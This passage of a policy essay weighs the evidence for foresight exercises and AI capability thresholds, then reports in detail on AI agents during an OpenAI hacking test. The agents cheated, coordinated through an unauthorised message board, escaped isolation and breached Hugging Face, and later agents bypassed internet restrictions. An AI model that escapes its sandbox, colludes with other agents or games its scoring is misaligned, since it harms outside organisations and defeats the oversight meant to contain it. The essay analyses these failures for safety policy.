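Britain failed to fix weaknesses identified in both its coronavirus and influenza exercises. In Exercise Alice, participants imagined a coronavirus outbreak and identified testing and quarantine as areas to work on, but the health department did not do that work. The influenza exercises repeatedly showed that social care could not cope with a surge of patients. This weakness would matter in any pandemic, and it was still there in 2020.

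British planners failed to imagine the scale that an outbreak of a new disease could reach. None of their exercises covered a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza, so nobody rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. According to Hallett, no one in the health department or its public health agency considered the two 2016 exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Even if the department had completed every action from Exercise Alice, it would probably have had a good plan for hundreds of cases but only the beginnings of one for millions.

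A rough calculation shows why follow-through may deserve more attention. Suppose an exercise identifies 60 percent of the measures that would help in the next emergency, and officials complete 8 out of every 22, as they had with Cygnus by June 2020. They would then have about 22 percent of the useful measures in place. Using better scenarios to identify 90 percent of the useful measures would raise this to 33 percent, while completing 90 percent of the measures identified by the original scenarios would raise it to 54 percent. The 60 percent figure is invented, and the calculation treats all measures as equally valuable, although in practice some matter more than others.

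South Korea and Taiwan expanded their capacity to test and isolate people before 2020, after outbreaks of MERS and SARS respectively, and both contained Covid-19 quickly at first. Their success is good evidence that these preparations helped. But because the preparations followed real outbreaks, it is weak evidence that an exercise would have persuaded a government to pay for them.

Some British preparation helped by accident. Oliver Dowden, a former minister, told the Inquiry that planning for a "no deal" Brexit had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to other work. He had an interest in defending that decision, but spare staff are plausibly useful in almost any emergency.

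The UK government has since set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience. Hallett also wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design. More exercises will help only if someone is responsible for carrying out the resulting recommendations.

### Disease X

In February 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of priorities for research, to try to prepare for a disease without guessing its form. The name stands for the knowledge that a germ not yet known to make people ill could cause a serious international epidemic, according to WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts*. Healio's *WHO prioritizes ‘Disease X’ in R&D blueprint* (2018) quoted WHO as saying that it wanted research relevant to an unknown disease as well as to the named ones.

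Researchers can develop vaccine methods that they could quickly adapt to a new germ, even though nobody can make a vaccine against Disease X itself. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* describes how CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, has invested in such methods with Disease X in mind. The first people outside clinical trials received a Covid-19 vaccine less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* attributes this speed partly to technologies that existed before anyone identified the virus, along with very large investments and a concerted research effort.

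The Disease X label probably contributed only a little. Scientists had been working on these technologies for years before 2018, and WHO's list already named SARS and MERS, which was reason enough to study coronaviruses. *Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 and disease enhancement* treats Covid-19 as a case of Disease X, but one could equally call it a new form of a disease already on the list.

The label led to even less preparation outside the laboratory. Britain had no system for mass testing or contact tracing in January 2020, almost two years after WHO added Disease X to its list of priority diseases. A government that put "attack X" on its list of AI risks could expect the same result unless it also gave someone a budget for measures, such as backups, that help against any attack.

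### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Pandemic planning is a single case, and nobody can rerun it without the exercises. Researchers can at least compare what people think before and after they use scenarios, but few have.

The early experiments were about overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the right answer, they are usually wrong much more than 10 percent of the time. In 1993 Schoemaker reported two experiments showing that scenarios could widen these ranges. He suggested that scenarios work by using one bias against another. People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. A vivid story can therefore make them take seriously an outcome they had dismissed too quickly.

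In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found, on the contrary, that scenarios could make people more confident. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found only three earlier experiments, all on students. They ran three more with experts who were making real plans.

*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) reports a study of experts who worked on transport infrastructure, much of which lasts for decades. Two to six days before a workshop, each expert judged whether each of several elements of the infrastructure should receive investment. The researchers compared these answers with the judgements the experts made after working with scenarios. The study used four scenarios, and the companies and agencies involved intended to use the results in their planning.

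Using several scenarios did not change the experts' confidence on average, but it did change their opinions of particular investments. Experts came to favour an investment more if they had found it useful in a given scenario, and less if they had found it useless.

This is the best evidence that scenarios affect the judgement of people who make such decisions. It also means that whoever picks the scenarios has considerable influence. If a health ministry works through a story in which attackers destroy hospital records, its staff will probably favour backups afterwards, whether or not that kind of attack is the most likely. The experiments could not show whether the experts' new opinions were better, because nobody will know for decades which investments turned out well.

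Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, describes a more worrying effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts worked through detailed scenarios, they raised the probability of each one without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities added up to more than one. The effect was stronger among the flexible thinkers who were otherwise the better forecasters.

An invented example shows how this could change a decision. Before an exercise, an official puts the probability of no harm at 90 percent, harm in the foreseen form at 6 percent and harm in an unforeseen form at 4 percent. Afterwards she says 85, 15 and 10, which add up to 110. If she scales these down to total 100, the combined probability of harm is about 23 percent, up from 10. Given the losses in the decision table, this increase is enough to move her from waiting to the plan with triggers, although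 she has learned nothing new about the world.

She may still be closer to the truth than before if she had been neglecting harms she found hard to picture. Nobody can tell from the exercise alone whether it corrected one error or added another. An agency could reduce the problem by having people who did not take part estimate the probabilities, much as Carpenter and colleagues would separate writers from underwriters.

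### Companies that practise foresight

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) tried to measure results directly by assessing how well companies' foresight practices matched their needs in 2008, then checking the same companies' performance in 2015. The better-prepared companies were more profitable and had grown more in market value.

The researchers assessed foresight before 2015, so that year's profits cannot have paid for it. But good managers may both invest in foresight and run a profitable company, even if the foresight adds nothing to profits. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are well run, and 40 of these practise foresight, compared with 10 of the 50 badly run ones. Suppose also that 60 percent of well-run companies and 20 percent of badly run ones beat their industry, whether or not they practise foresight. Then 52 percent of the companies with foresight would beat their industry, compared with 28 percent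 of those without it.

Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between companies, but the quality of management is hard to measure. To rule it out as the explanation, they would have to choose at random which companies use foresight. Even then, the results might not apply to governments, because preparing for a rare disaster is rather different from spotting a new market early.

### Exercises about AI

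There is less evidence from the field of AI. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a mid-2025 survey, conducted with the OECD, of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. The survey covered how they use AI in their work and what they think of it, but did not measure whether foresight had improved any decision.

About two-thirds of the practitioners used AI, and 63 percent of those users developed scenarios with it. They mainly valued the time it saved. Some said that AI systems struggle to identify unlikely events and possible disruptions because they draw on existing knowledge, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to find forms of harm that nobody has described. The World Economic Forum also reports that 22 percent of the users expected AI to greatly increase the role of foresight in decisions, compared with 11 percent of non-users, but these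 are the hopes of people who do foresight professionally.

Governments and research institutes also run exercises and wargames about AI, in which people play officials or companies in an invented crisis. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the decisions people made after a 2025 or 2026 exercise with those they would have made without it.

Players often say that a game changed their minds, and they are probably right, given what Phadnis and colleagues found. Better evidence would be a budget or law that officials changed after an exercise, with a dated record of their earlier plan and their reasons for changing it. That would show that the exercise changed the decision, but not that the new decision was better.

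### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test foresight exercises and follow-through separately by randomly assigning hospitals to four groups. The first group would plan as usual. The second would also run a foresight exercise on cyberattacks. The third would skip the exercise but get a budget for protection and a manager who must report on how it is spent. The fourth would get the exercise, the budget and the manager.

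A year later, a separate team would run a surprise drill based on a kind of attack that none of the exercises had covered, such as an AI system that quietly alters the doses in patients' records. The researchers would count how many hospitals noticed the problem and kept treating patients safely.

If the second group did no better than the first, but the fourth did better than the third, exercises would be worth running only where someone has the means to act on their findings. If the third and fourth groups did equally well, the government should spend the money on defences rather than exercises.

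The study would have to be large. If 40 percent of hospitals passed the drill without an exercise and 60 percent with one, researchers would need about 95 hospitals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships of public services that plan for emergencies in England and Wales, would be too few. With 21 forums in each group, the difference would have to be about 40 percentage points for researchers to have the same chance of detecting it.

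Ministers take the biggest decisions, but nobody can assign national governments to groups like this. An easier step would be for governments to publish each exercise's recommendations with a deadline and the name of the person responsible. Outsiders could then see within a year or two whether the government had done the work. After the next emergency, they could also check which recommendations would have helped, including those that nobody carried out.

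## Have thresholds worked when harm took an unforeseen form?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI put safeguards on several models before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous. They published their reasons at the time, so outsiders can check the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a safety test, and the safeguards that OpenAI's thresholds had triggered did not cover tests.

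### Safeguards that came before proof

The table shows the main cases of precautionary activation.

| Date | Model | What the company could not rule out | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | That the model needed Anthropic's next level of protection | Strengthened defences against misuse and theft |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Real help for a novice who wants to cause severe biological harm | Added refusals, automatic flags and expert review |
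| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Serious help with attacks on well-defended systems | Applied cyber safeguards and strengthened them at each later launch |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on many well-protected systems without human guidance | Paused some internal work and extended monitoring |

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, uncertainty about a model's capabilities could be enough to require stronger safeguards. According to the company's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, it had to apply the next level of safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if staff had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Staff had not determined this for Claude Opus 4. The next level, ASL-3, is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

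Anthropic could apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards at once because it had started preparing them early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began the work when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because staff expected that a later model might. But it released Claude Sonnet 4 under the older standard.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but chose the High rating as a precaution. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes a member of staff as saying that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same explanation for that model.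 *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends this kind of caution to other developers.

OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cyberattacks. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated that way.

Astra is the clearest case, because later tests confirmed OpenAI's suspicion. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra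 that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

OpenAI then ran more tests. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of hacking skill, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. So the testers built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also used two flaws that nobody had reported while solving the problems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. If OpenAI had waited for that rating, the stricter controls would have come 25 days later.

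It is much harder to tell whether the safeguards on the earlier models prevented any harm. As with forecasts of catastrophes, a year or two without incident is very weak evidence either way. The cases show that companies sometimes act on a threshold while they are still unsure, which critics of voluntary commitments might have doubted. Companies seldom announce that they should have acted and didn't, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often that happens.

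### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (May 2025) described the original policy as requiring the company to hold back a model that tests had shown to be too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked those safeguards. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

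The exception makes sense if a pause by one careful developer would only let a less careful one take the lead, because people would then face the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards.

Critics saw the change as a retreat. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Mengesha had already criticized a related provision as a relaxation of Anthropic's commitments. The provision allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them.

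The exception is also very wide. Two companies cannot both have a significant lead over each other, so if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause. This is a serious weakness when the form of a harm is unknown, because a pause is one of the few measures that work against almost any danger from a new model. But even the old pledge depended on someone noticing that the safeguards were inadequate, and at OpenAI that summer, the people who could have stopped the tests did not notice in time.

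### The test that became an attack

OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well a model can attack software. For these tests, it switches off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have, because they would hide what the model can do. The agents are supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it did not plan to release.

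Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from this group. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use a shared service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. It estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many joined despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task, while others refused. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own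 code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private collections of its code.

The two investigations describe the motive a little differently. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main cause, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many agents already had an answer they could have submitted, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Preventing access to the answers would therefore not have removed much of the agents' motive.

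### What people noticed, and when

Staff had several chances to stop the tests. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July response |
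| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
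| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the attack the next day |

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the attack when it disclosed it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. By the time OpenAI shut the tests down, its agents had been outside the test environment, on and off, for about eight weeks.

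A rule that testing stops whenever agents leave their environment would have been enough to stop the test on 27 June, without anyone having to predict an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

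This part of the story depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside researchers to a short period around the attack, excluding the earlier events in training, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They say they worried that harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI separately hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings.

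### Why no threshold stopped it

OpenAI already listed cyberattacks as a serious risk, had set High and Critical thresholds for them, and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. This familiar kind of harm took a new form because the attackers were the company's own agents, working together without permission, and no human had asked them to attack anyone.

The High rating brought safeguards, but OpenAI had designed them mainly to guard against customers misusing a released model, and they did not fully apply to internal tests. One of the two models was not for release, so a pre-release check would never have covered it. The Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

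Companies run tests like ExploitGym partly to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. They remove safeguards to get an accurate answer, which makes the test itself more dangerous as models improve. A company that doesn't yet know how capable a model is should therefore protect the test as though the model had already crossed the threshold.

OpenAI was also not monitoring the tests that led to the attack. Before July, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it concentrated its monitoring on everyday internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Ranking risks like this is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it works badly against a harm nobody has imagined, because the harm can come from something low on the list.

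Some critics had seen part of the gap. In July 2025 the post *ChatGPT Agent* said it was unclear which capabilities would trigger OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models. The main capability seemed to be "autonomy", which the company apparently did not measure. Mengesha argued before the attack that companies' policies controlled releases well but had no triggers for several other kinds of failure, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control and then gets stuck.

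Other companies had the same problem. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By December, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* listed agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that had escaped their testing environments.

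### The pauses that followed

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let this work resume case by case. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

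OpenAI gave both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the slowdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much it would have slowed down because of test results alone. Test results did lead directly to the pause in some Astra work on 7 August, but this was less than three weeks after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, when its staff had good reason to take a worrying test seriously. In 2025, the company had responded to similar doubts about biological weapons by adding safeguards and releasing the model.

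OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools. It is also writing rules on who may stop a run and which behaviour staff must report, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between agents. These behaviours are good triggers for acting on harm of an unknown form because staff can judge how an agent treats its restrictions without guessing its purpose.

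According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour, so they may do less well against something new. People at the company had also noticed signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach and again two weeks before it, and an earlier alert is useful only if the person who gets it is willing to stop the test.

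OpenAI also found that its normal product safeguards can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. But if 700 agents had joined an attack without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven. Even a few agents could still matter, since a single agent started the main message board.

The company tested Astra on the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting ways to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But with so many agents running, some could still cheat. If Astra had passed 100 such tests, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3 percent, or 300 out of 10,000 agents. The tests also closely resemble the July attack, so they are weaker evidence about a different kind of escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting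 harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

In another escape soon afterwards, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The isolation had failed again, but the response took days instead of weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI then shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

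### What would settle the question

In each published case where companies had described the harm in advance, such as novices getting help with biological weapons, thresholds led them to add safeguards before the risk was proven. Investigators have examined only one unforeseen form of harm in detail. Thresholds did not stop it, and people inside the company missed or dismissed the early signs. Sceptics of thresholds would expect this difference, but one detailed case is too little to show how large it is.

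Supporters of thresholds can fairly say that the events of July showed where thresholds were missing, and that companies can extend them to training and testing. Sceptics can reply that the next harm will come from somewhere the new thresholds do not cover. To judge who is closer to the truth, outsiders would need a record of every escape and near miss at every large developer, including those that hurt nobody. For each one, the company should give the dates when the first sign appeared, when someone with the power to stop the activity was first told, and when the activity actually stopped. It should also state how many agents it was running, because five escapes among a thousand agents are much more worrying than five among a million.

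Companies could also let outside teams stage harmless escapes without warning staff. If staff stopped all ten in time, one could be 95 percent confident that they would stop at least 74 percent of similar escapes. The outside teams would have to keep inventing new kinds of escape, and the result would still apply only to the kinds that people can think of.

OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that helped produce the research model. It suspects that training agents to work together on tasks had taught them to cooperate where they should not. METR wants outside investigators to be able to test explanations like this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the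 training data. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would remove part of that data and see whether the behaviour changed.

If such investigations found that most escapes follow a visible rise in boundary-breaking during training, companies could set a threshold for that rise and stop a run early, even without knowing what the agents would eventually do. If the escapes had no common warning sign, another threshold would help little, and companies would depend on stronger isolation and on people ready to shut a test down before they understand what has gone wrong.
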